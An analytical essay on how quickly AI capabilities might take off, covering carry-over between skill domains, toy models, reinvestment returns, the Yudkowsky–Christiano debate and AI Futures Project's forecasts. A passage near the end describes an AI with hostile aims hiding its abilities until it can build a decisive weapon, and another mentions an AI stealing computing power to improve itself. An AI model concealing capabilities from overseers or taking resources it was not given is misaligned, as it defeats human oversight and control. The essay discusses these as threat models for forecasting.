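Tool-making would explain why people can find evidence for both short and long distances between domains. Practice at chess does little for piano playing, but a chess player can learn the piano with the same brain. The two domains are therefore close in the brain design they require, though far apart in the practice they require.

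Improvements to the tool-making process would help in every domain, but mostly by making learning faster. Suppose a better process cuts the time needed to learn any subject from 1,000 hours to 500. A system that already knows chess would still need 500 hours to learn surgery. How long that delays the system depends on how fast it can practise and how many subjects it can study at once.

The human brain is only weak evidence about what machines will be like, because engineers could start afresh. As the essay acknowledges, evolution may have started with an ensemble design long before humans existed and had no way to switch to something more compact.

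### Which premises are matters of fact

Some of these disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. *What General Intelligence Requires* defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use skills in any domain, given enough time and information. Under that definition, LeCun can point to domains where humans fail and deny that humans have general intelligence. If the phrase instead means whatever makes humans capable in so many more domains than chimpanzees, humans have it by definition, and the only open question is what it consists of.

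The same ambiguity affects judgements about AI. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego reports that four scholars there concluded that current language models are already AGI by reasonable standards. According to The Decoder's article *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, LeCun denies that such models are intelligent at all, because he thinks real intelligence is shown by solving new problems without prior training. LeCun and the four scholars could agree about every test result and still disagree about whether the models are intelligent.

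Forecasters can avoid much of this argument by counting skills. In *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, from the same supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that two people who are each better at one thing may be hard to rank, but say it becomes silly to insist that they are equal if one of them is better at two thousand things. An AI that outdoes people at two thousand important skills would matter a great deal, whatever anyone called it. But counting skills doesn't show how the AI acquired them. To predict how soon it will acquire the next thousand, a forecaster needs to know whether the first two thousand made learning any easier.

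That is a question of fact, and so is whether human brains differ from chimpanzee brains by a few changes or very many. Hanson told AI Impacts that he would be influenced by evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains, and by examples of single innovations that greatly improved a whole system.

The second half of the general-intelligence assumption, that general ability is the natural route to high skill, is a factual claim about the resources needed to reach that skill. Researchers can't rerun human evolution, but they can test the claim in AI by training one model on many subjects and several others on one subject each, then comparing the results. The single model would get the same training budget as the others combined.

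## How carry-over between domains changes the speed of takeoff

Even if strong evidence showed that ability is general and most domains are close together, a forecaster would need a further reason to expect a fast takeoff, because skills that improve together can improve slowly. People who expect a fast takeoff rely on three such reasons, often without separating them.

### From short distances to fast takeoff

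The simplest effect of strong carry-over is that many skills would reach human level at about the same time. If most of what makes a system good at programming also makes it good at chemistry and at reading people, then progress in one is usually progress in all of them. Any capability jump would be broad, so anyone who waited for the first superhuman skill before taking precautions against the others would have little time left.

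A system with one skill might also acquire the next one quickly, even if the two don't rise together. It could fail every test in the second domain until somebody set it to learn that domain. The speed of the jump then depends on how much learning remains, L(Y given X). If a person would need 100 more hours, a system that learns a hundred times as fast would need one. Some proposals for safe AI depend on this remaining amount being large. For instance, some people hope to build an AI that only makes predictions, or only drafts plans for humans to carry out. If such a system needs little more learning to act on its own, the restriction doesn't add much safety.

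The remaining reason is that effort spent on a shared ability improves performance in every domain, including AI research. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 40 for coding and 60 for choosing experiments, interpreting results and other work. Doubling the speed of coding alone cuts the project to 80 days. Improving an ability that all of the work depends on, so that everything goes twice as fast, cuts it to 50. A second doubling cuts the project to 70 days if only coding speeds up and to 25 if all of the work does. Faster coding alone can never bring it below 60. Shorter projects bring the next improvement sooner, so an AI gains more from improving itself when domains are close together.

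### A toy model

A small model can show how these effects combine. It is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Skill in domain i grows each year by

p × v + (1 − p) × u_i

where v is the speed at which a shared ability improves, u_i is the speed of learning that helps only in domain i, and p is the shared fraction, the weight that the shared ability carries. In the terms of Arbital's *Distances between cognitive domains*, a large p means that general background does most of the work and little is left to make the domain distinct.

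Let v be 2. Let u be 3 for coding, where a computer can check the answers, and 0.5 for psychology, where feedback from people is slow. Both skills start at 0, and human level is 10.

With p = 0.9, coding improves by 2.1 points a year and psychology by 1.85. They reach human level after 4.8 and 5.4 years, about 8 months apart. With p = 0.1, the rates are 2.9 and 0.65, and they reach human level after 3.4 and 15.4 years, 12 years apart.

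If an AI with human-level coding speeds up improvement in the shared ability fivefold, v becomes 10. With p = 0.9, psychology is at 8.8 when this happens and then improves by 9.05 points a year, so it needs about 7 more weeks. With p = 0.1, psychology is at 2.2 and improves by 1.45 points a year, so it needs 5.4 years. If the AI also speeds up domain-specific learning fivefold, the 5.4 years falls to 2.4.

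| | p = 0.9 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding reaches human level | 4.8 years | 3.4 years |
| Psychology reaches human level, with no speed-up | 5.4 years | 15.4 years |
| Gap with no speed-up | 8 months | 12 years |
| Gap if the shared part speeds up fivefold | 7 weeks | 5.4 years |
| Gap if both parts speed up fivefold | 7 weeks | 2.4 years |

Speeding up the shared part shrinks the gap almost fivefold when p is 0.9, but only about twofold when p is 0.1, because the shared part is then a smaller portion of what psychology depends on. In both cases, someone tracking only psychology would see a break in the trend. In the year after coding arrives, psychology skill would improve as much as it had in 4.9 earlier years if p is 0.9, or 2.2 earlier years if p is 0.1.

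With these numbers, coding arrives sooner when the domains are far apart, because the specialised route to coding is faster than the shared one. Someone who thinks the domains are far apart therefore has no general reason to expect the first superhuman skill to come late, but should expect the other skills to come late.

Without the speed-up, there is no fast takeoff even at p = 0.9. Psychology takes 5.4 years to go from 0 to 10 and would take another 5.4 years to go from 10 to 20. The shared ability makes the skills reach a given level at around the same time, but something else has to make them improve faster.

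The model is simplified in several ways. It switches the speed-up on at a single moment, but even weak systems can help with AI research. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Alexander, 2022) gives the example of a researcher who programs faster with Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. Earlier help would bring both dates forward and spread the acceleration over a longer period. The model also uses one value of p for every domain and skill level, though coding surely has more in common with mathematics than with psychology, and carry-over can shrink as the required skill rises. Finally, it doesn't include limits on hardware or on how many easy improvements remain.

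The model's most doubtful assumption is that shared ability can make up for any amount of missing domain knowledge. If v rose a thousandfold, psychology would arrive within about two weeks of coding even at p = 0.1, which implies that a clever enough system could understand people without learning anything about them. Suppose instead that nine of the ten points in each domain can come only from domain-specific learning. At 0.5 points a year, psychology's nine points take 18 years however good the shared ability becomes, while coding's nine take 3. The gap is then 15 years, and only faster learning within psychology can reduce it. There is a separate dispute about whether that learning could speed up, since it depends on practice and data from the world.

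### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

The fivefold speed-up is an assumption, and much of the disagreement about takeoff is over whether anything like it would happen. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) says this argument leaves out the deciding quantity, which is how much further improvement each improvement yields. He calls this "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI could use its abilities to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which would improve its abilities, and then use the improved abilities to do the same again.

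He introduces the idea with the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team built at the University of Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of neutrons each neutron produced. When k is below 1, the reaction dies away. Fermi's reactor reached a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down.

The pile grew that slowly only because it relied on the 0.6% of neutrons that emerge after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without them, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The same gain per round can thus give growth rates that differ by a factor of about 1,200, depending on how long each round takes. For AI, a round of rewriting software could be short, while one that requires a new chip factory would take years.

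One of the three outcomes Yudkowsky sketches is a "fizzle", in which the metaphorical k is below 1. Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing for each equal gain in performance, so an amount of work w might improve an AI only by log(w). If w is 1,000, the gain is 3, using base-10 logarithms. Adding that gain to the work and trying again yields log(1,003), or 3.0013, and further rounds add practically nothing.

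In a "combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for many decades. AI gradually does more of the world's mental work and growth speeds up, perhaps until output doubles every few months, but each AI contributes only a tiny fraction of the progress. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, though he notes that Hanson had not confirmed it. In an "explosion", one AI gets returns well above 1 from changes it can make immediately, such as rewriting its own code or buying or stealing computing power. By the time it runs out of such changes, it is capable enough to invent better hardware.

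Domain distance affects which of these is more likely, because improving an AI takes many kinds of work. If gains in one kind carry over to the others, each round of reinvestment returns more. People who give more weight to general intelligence also tend to expect higher returns on reinvestment. But carry-over doesn't guarantee a high k, because a shared ability could be useful in every part of AI research and still become steadily harder to improve.

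Yudkowsky bases his case for high returns partly on history. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that gains in intelligence did not become exponentially harder. Humans also never reinvested the gains from farming or science in larger brains or faster neurons, as an AI could. He acknowledges that the evolutionary comparison is greatly oversimplified. It also concerns the returns to natural selection, and no one knows how many months of engineering would correspond to a million years of selection.

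Research on science itself gives some evidence for low returns. Alexander mentions findings that discoveries tend to arrive at a constant rate even as the number of researchers grows exponentially, as one would expect if the easy discoveries are made first. He thought other factors were outweighing this effect in AI. The number of researchers also isn't quite the right input, since adding researchers of the same ability differs from making each one more able.

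Rapid gains might not require reinvestment. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that near Einstein's level, small differences in intelligence make large differences to what a mind can achieve. Einstein was somewhat better than other leading physicists at seeing deep connections and achieved far more, yet his brain didn't need three times as much training as theirs. Similarly small changes to an AI's design could then have large effects before the AI had improved itself. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because nearly all the credit for a discovery goes to whoever makes it first. A physicist who would have reached the same result five years later looks far less productive than Einstein but may have been only slightly less able.

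### Fast takeoff when domains are far apart

Speed and scale could produce a fast takeoff without a deep general ability. An AI might use methods no better than a human brain's but run many times faster, spread across several computing clusters, and pass information between its copies much more quickly than people can talk. In an example that Alexander quotes from *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a mind running a million times as fast as a human would get through a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and through the years from the birth of Socrates to the death of Alan Turing in less than 21 hours.

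In the toy model, a speed-up of this kind can outweigh the distance between domains. If an AI with human-level coding made both the shared and the domain-specific learning a hundred times faster, psychology would follow in about 6 weeks even with p = 0.1, slightly sooner than with p = 0.9 and a fivefold speed-up. But the speed-up would help less with anything that depends on experiments, construction or other people, because only the thinking gets faster. Alexander makes the same qualification about computer chip design, where other inputs would limit progress at such speeds.

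The other possibility is that an AI could acquire many special skills with little work. Human brains can't evolve a new region for each new subject, so people use regions that evolved for other purposes. An AI that was very good at programming could write itself a dedicated system for each subject. Suppose 50 domains have nothing in common, and each takes human engineers 1,000 hours to cover but takes the AI 20. The AI would cover all 50 in 1,000 hours, or about 6 weeks of continuous work. Carry-over between any two of them would be zero, since each takes 20 hours whether or not the AI has covered the others. Someone who measured only carry-over would conclude that the domains were as far apart as they could be, and would miss how soon the AI could cover them all.

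An ability to build tools for any subject could reasonably be called a kind of general intelligence, and it resembles the flexible tool-making that some people attribute to human brains. Whatever we call it, the forecast depends on whether programming skill is enough to build a good system for diplomacy or surgery, or whether each system also needs data that the AI programmer can't write for itself.

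### General ability that arrives slowly

Takeoff can also be slow even when domains are close together, because the shared fraction p affects the ratio between arrival times and not their scale. If every rate in the toy model were a tenth as large, coding would take 48 years with p = 0.9 and psychology 54. Psychology would still take about 14% longer than coding, but the gap between them would grow from several months to several years.

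General ability might also first appear in a machine that can learn nearly anything, but only slowly or badly. Christiano suggested in 2018 that researchers could probably already build systems that would in theory learn without limit, and that nobody bothered because such systems would be extremely slow. If he was right, general ability could exist for years before it mattered, and the speed of takeoff would depend on how quickly it improved.

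Even a strong general intelligence might change little. In Yudkowsky's fizzle scenario, engineers can build a machine as intelligent as John von Neumann, but it does less interesting work than he did because he and his contemporaries have already made the easy discoveries. A million such machines accomplish only slightly more than one, and employing people costs less. Yudkowsky doesn't expect this outcome, but it shows that someone could fully accept the general-intelligence assumption and still deny that takeoff will be fast or happen at all.

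### Do weaker versions come first?

In 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about whether weaker versions of a powerful AI would arrive first and make the jump in capabilities more gradual. Christiano had defended gradual takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. World output currently doubles about every 25 years, and he predicted that a four-year doubling would come before the first one-year doubling. He gave a fast takeoff a probability of about a third. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus nearly agreed, giving his version a 69% chance when Alexander wrote about the dispute in 2022.

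Christiano argues that anyone who can build an extremely powerful AI could have built a slightly worse one a little earlier, and that the earlier one would still be worth a great deal. If an investor can fund an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier someone could have profited by spending half as much on an AI that would transform the world. Competition for these profits leads developers to build the intermediate systems. He concludes that the world will have changed a lot by the time AI becomes dangerous, and that there will have been plenty of warning, though the warning may last only a few years.

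Yudkowsky accepts that every powerful system has precursors, but he denies that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have 95% of the effect, or even 10%. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, but these weren't machines that flew 80% slower. A year before Bitcoin, there was no cryptocurrency with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Similarly, an AI that has 19 of the 20 necessary insights could be of little use.

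Alexander illustrates the point with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 results in only a minor paper about a benchmark, while the rise from 66 to 200 changes everything, even though the rate of progress is the same.

Yudkowsky cites nuclear weapons and AlphaGo as examples of sudden progress, while Christiano cites the Industrial Revolution and the gradual improvement of chess programs, ships and computers. Alexander thinks such comparisons can support almost any conclusion. AlphaGo does little to settle the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Yudkowsky sees it as a break in the trend, and Christiano replies that little money had gone into computer Go before DeepMind put a large team on it. Christiano expects fewer such surprises once companies are spending enormous sums on AI and competing for every improvement.

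The example they discussed most was the leap from chimpanzees to humans, which Yudkowsky takes as evidence that a small change in design can broadly increase ability. As *Continuing the takeoffs debate* explains, Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for the relevant skills. He argues that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had always selected for the ability to accumulate culture, and that AI developers will select for usefulness the whole time. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products but forgot to set up a sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, but a company that cared about profit would never have been in that position.

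Yudkowsky answers that a small change which opens up many domains at once evidently exists, whatever evolution was selecting for, and that developers could come across it too. He accepts a weak version of Christiano's reply. By analogy, an industry that wants speed will build propeller planes before jets, while evolution, which got no benefit from propellers, might reach a jet engine directly. He regarded GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as something like a paper aeroplane. But he doubts that the AI equivalent of propeller planes will have time to double the world economy before somebody builds the equivalent of a jet.

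Christiano's reply works only if developers are selecting for the ability that eventually causes the jump, or for something close to it. If partial versions of that ability have little commercial value, companies could spend years improving a shallower competence that sells well, then find the deeper kind late and suddenly, much as evolution did. But companies have a strong incentive to find partial versions early if those versions are valuable and carry over even modestly to paid work in many fields. Short distances between domains therefore support Christiano's reply, because a weak general ability that slightly improves fifty products is worth far more than one that slightly improves a single product.

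Christiano and Yudkowsky had a similar exchange about self-improvement. Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that a nuclear pile behaves very differently when each neutron produces 0.999 new neutrons on average than when it produces 1.001. At 0.999, one neutron leads to about 1,000 in total before the reaction dies out, while at 1.001 the reaction grows without limit. He added that the mediocre AI might come only a month or an hour before the great one.

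The threshold is real, but growth just above it can be slow. At k = 1.001, doubling takes 693 rounds, which is 13 years if each round takes a week and a month if each takes an hour. Alexander also doubts the analogy with neutrons, because an AI's improvements don't decay, so any system that can keep improving itself is above the threshold in some sense. He thinks Christiano would describe AI research as a mixture of human and machine labour in which the human part shrinks. On that view, the human work needed for a breakthrough will fall to a thousandth of an hour before it reaches zero, so removing the last human makes little difference. Yudkowsky could reply that no AI can do two-thirds of the work of groundbreaking research without being able to do all of it. Alexander finds that implausible, since some laboratories surely have interns who do much of the work but still need a brilliant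 professor for some problems.

Christiano's gradual process could itself be very quick. At one point he imagined AI making the whole field of AI research twice as fast, then twice as fast again after another six months, and again after three. If each interval were half the one before, the intervals would add up to

6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months

and the speed would pass any limit within a year. Something would obviously intervene before then, but there is no jump anywhere in the sequence. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a later post on the same blog as Alexander's account, compares such a takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous at every point and still no place to ski. It describes a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

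Part of the disagreement is about what outsiders would see. Yudkowsky expects regulation and institutional habits to keep useful AI out of the economy. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day hardly matters if approval takes months. He also thinks an AI with hostile aims would hide its abilities until it could win. In Alexander's example, an AI has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months, and it would need 800 to build a decisive weapon. Its best plan is to do nothing suspicious for a year. World output could then stay on trend until the end while the AI's abilities rose smoothly. Christiano's four-year doubling of output would never happen, even though he would have been right that the technology improves smoothly.

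Christiano and Yudkowsky could agree about domain distance and still disagree about takeoff. In the toy model, both could accept p = 0.9 but disagree about v. Christiano expects the shared ability to improve steadily from a weak start, so that AI is mediocre at many things before it is superb at them. Yudkowsky expects an important part of that ability to be missing until late and then to arrive more or less whole. If the distance between domains is short, a late arrival has broader effects, because everything that depends on the missing part improves at once, but the short distance doesn't make a late arrival more likely.

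Alexander mostly sided with Christiano, because he thought that a long stretch in which better technology brings no gain, followed by superintelligence, is a specific prediction that needs specific evidence. Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to test, since both expected steady progress for some time and Yudkowsky expected a break from it only near the end. A few months later they settled on a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Yudkowsky gave an AI somewhat better odds than Christiano did of winning it before 2025, and Alexander wasn't sure what the result would imply about takeoff.

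## How takeoff models get from AI research to all other work

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff mostly by analogy. Several groups have since built models that use equations and estimated numbers instead. The most detailed is the AI Futures Model, which AI Futures Project released in December 2025 and has updated several times. Nearly all of it describes the work of improving AI software. A much cruder step then converts skill at that work into skill at everything else, and that step contains most of the model's assumptions about domain distance.

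### From coding to self-improvement

The model measures progress in effective compute, the amount of computing power that developers would need to produce an AI system of a given ability with today's training methods. If a company doubles its computing power and finds a training method that needs half as much for the same result, its effective compute rises fourfold.

In AI Futures Project's forecast, AI takes over coding first. To estimate when, the forecasters started with a finding by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, that time horizons on coding tasks were growing exponentially. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. The forecasters extended the trend to the horizon an Automated Coder might need, then adjusted for slower growth in computing power, for the help AI already gives to AI research, and for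 the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

Changing that last adjustment could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). METR's own model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model.

The next skill is research taste, which means choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. Faster coding lets a project set up experiments sooner, and better taste lets it learn more from each one. Domain distance already matters here, because forecasters have to guess how much research taste a system will have by the time it can take over coding.

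Kokotajlo thinks that once AI agents speed up coding tenfold or a hundredfold, their research taste should be starting to improve significantly too. With his December settings, the model's coding speed reached about ten times normal in May 2030, when AI had as much taste as the median researcher at an AI company. This assumes that the two skills carry over to each other considerably, even though a programmer can often test code within seconds and a research direction may take a year to evaluate. The forecasters also correlated the two skills, so taste tends to improve quickly in simulations where coding does.

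Once AI is better than people at all of AI research, its own improvements determine how fast it progresses. The takeoff model has five milestones along the way, each with a test.

| Milestone | What it means | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | AI can replace a project's entire coding staff | With 5% of the project's computing power, it is as productive alone as the human coders would be without AI |
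| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI can do all AI research, which makes human researchers obsolete | It also matches the research taste of a staff in which everyone is as good as the top researcher |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | AI is far better at research than any human | Its lead over the top researcher is twice the top researcher's lead over the median one |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI equals or beats the leading human experts in nearly every kind of mental work | It could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US |
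| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | It could do those jobs with a lead over the best human that is twice the best human's lead over the median professional |

In the tests for TED-AI and superintelligence, the system gets the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. A TED-AI must be able to do any 10% of the jobs at once with half of the AI computing power in the US.

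Allowing three months for learning makes the test easier to pass. A system that starts without any knowledge of tax law can still pass if it learns tax law by the deadline, so the test measures how much the system has left to learn and how fast it learns. The test also counts all jobs equally. A system could fail at 5% of remote jobs and still pass, even if those were the jobs that depend most on judging people's intentions. The test doesn't cover surgery or plumbing.

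### Whether each doubling comes sooner than the last

Better research taste makes each experiment more valuable, but new ideas get harder to find. How fast AI improves itself depends on the balance between these two effects. To isolate them, AI Futures Project imagines that AI already does all the research and that only its taste improves, while computing power and coding ability stay fixed. If each doubling of research speed then takes less time than the last, AI Futures Project calls this a "taste-only singularity".

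Let m be the number of times that taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. Let β measure how quickly ideas get harder to find, so that each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^β times as much research effort as the one before. The ratio between the length of one doubling of research speed and the length of the previous one is

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

In the median case, β is 0.315 and m is 0.248. Taste then doubles once for every four doublings of efficiency (1/0.248). Over those four doublings, the effort needed for the next one rises by a factor of about 2.4. Research is only twice as fast by then, so the next round takes about 2.4/2 = 1.2 times as long:

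b = 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.2

With only taste improving, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last, so b is 1.2. But the forecasters are very unsure about these parameters, and b is below 1 in 38% of their simulations. If the first doubling takes six months and b is 0.7, the next two take 4.2 and 2.9 months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 20 months. If b is 1.2, the next two take 7.2 and 8.6 months, and the total time grows without limit. Takeoffs in the full model are faster than b alone would suggest, because computing power keeps growing and coding still contributes a little.

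In this part of the model, the research-taste slope is how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows. In a comment on the April 2026 update, AI Futures Project's Eli Lifland called it by far the most important parameter for takeoff. Kokotajlo's median for it was 3.0 and Lifland's was 2.1. Using Lifland's number while keeping the rest of Kokotajlo's settings lengthened the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years.

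The slope affects b through m, which is proportional to the slope. Multiplying the slope by 3.0/2.1 would raise m from 0.248 to 0.354 and lower b from 1.2 to about 0.93, so doublings would speed up instead of slowing down.

In December, the forecasters estimated the slope from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various other measures. This assumes that research taste will behave like those other skills, though the approach is reasonable when direct evidence is scarce. By August, they had early results from a test of research taste by P-Zero Research, and AI Futures Project reports that Lifland raised his slope to 2.3 partly because of them. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, chose 2.69, and Kokotajlo stayed at 3. Halstead mentions a preliminary finding that the model Opus 5 was about as good as "expert humans" at P-Zero's tasks. The tasks have checkable answers,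 so they probably leave out much of what makes a good research director.

### The step from research ability to everything else

This applies to law, diplomacy and medicine only once the model converts research ability into general ability, a conversion AI Futures Project calls "very rough". A parameter sets how far a system's research ability must rise above a Superhuman AI Researcher's before the system counts as a TED-AI, measured in gaps between a median and a top human researcher. If the parameter is one gap, the model assumes that a system as far ahead of the top researcher as the top researcher is ahead of the median one also matches the best lawyers, analysts and negotiators.

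That setting uses one number to represent the distance from AI research to thousands of other domains. No domain can lag behind the rest, because a single quantity determines the system's ability in all of them.

The gap is a fairly clear unit within one profession. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses the example of a profession with 2 million members. Someone three standard deviations above the median ranks about 2,700th and someone at four ranks about 63rd, while five is just beyond the best person in the field. If a top researcher is at three, a Superintelligent AI Researcher is at nine, far beyond any human. But the scale only compares people within the same field, and a physicist five standard deviations above the median physicist may be a very ordinary negotiator.

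The August update clearly shows the model's reliance on a single number. The model's website began to show progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. In the model, however, the ECI is just effective compute converted to another scale. Each tenfold increase in training compute adds a fixed number of points, and the forecasters set the scale so that the score stood at 161 and was rising by 15 points a year. The new display therefore adds no independent evidence about the breadth of AI's abilities. AI Futures Project itself says that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

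There is a good argument that the distance from AI research to other work is short. A Superhuman AI Researcher has to do every part of AI research, including the part that is hardest for AI. That probably requires learning from few examples, planning long projects and making sense of ambiguous results. A system that can do all this should be able to learn many other jobs quickly. It also wouldn't need to be good at everything itself. Human researchers have made AI better at creative writing without being great writers, and an AI researcher could do the same.

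But a system could also become superb at AI research for reasons that don't carry over to other work. AI experiments run on computers, often finish quickly and produce a score, so developers can give a system an enormous amount of practice. AI research also makes little use of some abilities that other jobs depend on, such as interpreting camera images or calming an angry customer. And training a system to write well still requires examples of good writing, or readers to judge its drafts.

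An example with invented figures can illustrate how much a mistake in the conversion would matter. Suppose that after a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives, AI research has to double in speed seven times before AI matches top experts at everything else, and that the first doubling takes two months. Then suppose it has to double ten times instead, which is the same proportional increase as going from a slope of 2.1 to 3.0.

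| | Seven doublings | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| b = 0.7 | 6.1 months | 6.5 months |
| b = 1.2 | 26 months | 52 months |

The longer distance adds less than two weeks if doublings speed up and more than two years if they slow down. Someone confident of strong feedback therefore has little reason to worry about the conversion, as long as better research is enough to cover the distance. For someone who accepts the median case, the conversion could matter as much as anything else in the forecast. The example leaves out growth in computing power, which would shorten the longer times.

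The actual model is also sensitive to the conversion. A high enough setting can by itself stretch the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence beyond six and a half years, as can other changes. Yet the forecasters have much less evidence for this setting than for the slope. They can test a model's research taste against that of human experts today, but nobody can yet observe how readily a Superhuman AI Researcher learns law.

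### Forecasts from December 2025 to November 2026

With Lifland's parameters, the December 2025 model gave a 26% chance that AI would go from Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43% chance of under three years. Lifland's own estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%, because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy, and because he thought projects with vast amounts of AI labour would turn to research that needs less computing power. Neither reason concerns the conversion from AI research to other work. Kokotajlo made similar adjustments, and said he trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on dates.

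AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than either expected. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half closer, even though the new evidence was about coding. If effective compute determines every ability, any sign of faster progress in coding automatically brings forward the predicted dates for law and medicine.

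Forecasters don't have to accept that link. In a discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* on LessWrong, one commenter expected the Automated Coder somewhat sooner than Lifland did and TED-AI somewhat later. Someone could hold both views because they believe coding is further from other work than the model implies, or because they doubt the feedback.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a way to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive, based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponded to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of May 2028. Forecasts based on time horizons and on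 AI companies' revenue gave similar dates.

The same update made very fast takeoffs less likely, because the model now included the time it takes to retrain an AI system so that it can benefit from a new algorithm. Halstead also suspected the model was missing some delays of this kind, so he gave a 25% chance that the time from Automated Coder to TED-AI couldn't be shorter than six months. He thought that "epistemics and alignment" might hold up coding automation itself. An AI agent with excellent technical skills is of limited use if its reports are unreliable, and those two qualities may not improve at the same rate, so domain distance may matter even within a single job.

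In the comments at AI Futures Project, a reader of the August post pointed out that Kokotajlo's median date for TED-AI, November 2028, was oddly a month earlier than his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher. He most likely adjusted the two forecasts separately. Still, someone who expected a long delay between AI mastering AI research and mastering everything else would be unlikely to give those two dates.

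Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts again on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which was five months ahead of the scenario *AI 2027* on this measure. As a result, they all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. The evidence for a fast start to takeoff is considerably stronger than it was a year earlier, but it comes from the speed of AI research at one company, so it does little to show how far a Superhuman AI Researcher would be from mastering other work.

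### How other models handle the same step

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence in about a year. The forecasters chose 2027 because it was their most likely single year, though their median dates were somewhat later. The forecast behind the scenario listed milestones, mostly in AI research. For each gap between milestones, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need without AI, then divided by how much AI would be speeding up research at that point. If people would need four years and AI makes research ten times as fast, the gap takes about five months. They expected general abilities to improve along the way.

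In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalls that when they started writing, Kokotajlo's intuition was that AI already seemed very good at most things except long projects with many steps, so developers mainly had to train it to complete them. On that view, AI lacks the same skill in most domains, and acquiring it will improve AI in all of them together. AI 2027 also made a more aggressive assumption about feedback than the later AI Futures Model. It put b between 0.64 and 0.78, while only 17% of the later model's simulations have a b below 0.7.

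Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model divides work into many tasks and assumes that AI can do more of them as effective compute grows, with no separate step for getting from AI research to other work. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson's summary of his report, describes capabilities that rise continuously with training compute and better algorithms. The model's main assumption about breadth is the size of the gap in effective compute between an AI that can do 20% of tasks and one that can do all of them. If effective compute grows tenfold each year, a hundredfold gap takes two years to cross and a ten-thousandfold gap takes four. AI that can do some of the tasks speeds up research, which shortens these times.

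Davidson's gap is easier to examine than a single conversion number because users can change the parameters in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. The interactive model also reports the results of 10,000 simulations, plus a more aggressive set in which automating every task takes less compute. But the model puts all tasks on one scale. Two tasks that need the same compute become automatable on the same day, even if they have nothing in common, and a lack of data never prevents a task from being automated. The gap measures how much harder some tasks are than others and leaves out how much ability at one task carries over to another.

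GATE, Epoch AI's model, uses the same method. According to AI Futures Project, it predicts human-level AI in 2034 with its median parameters. Davidson's settings originally gave 2040, and newer data on computing power and algorithms bring that forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The developers of the two models don't claim that either describes well what happens after AI has automated all AI research.

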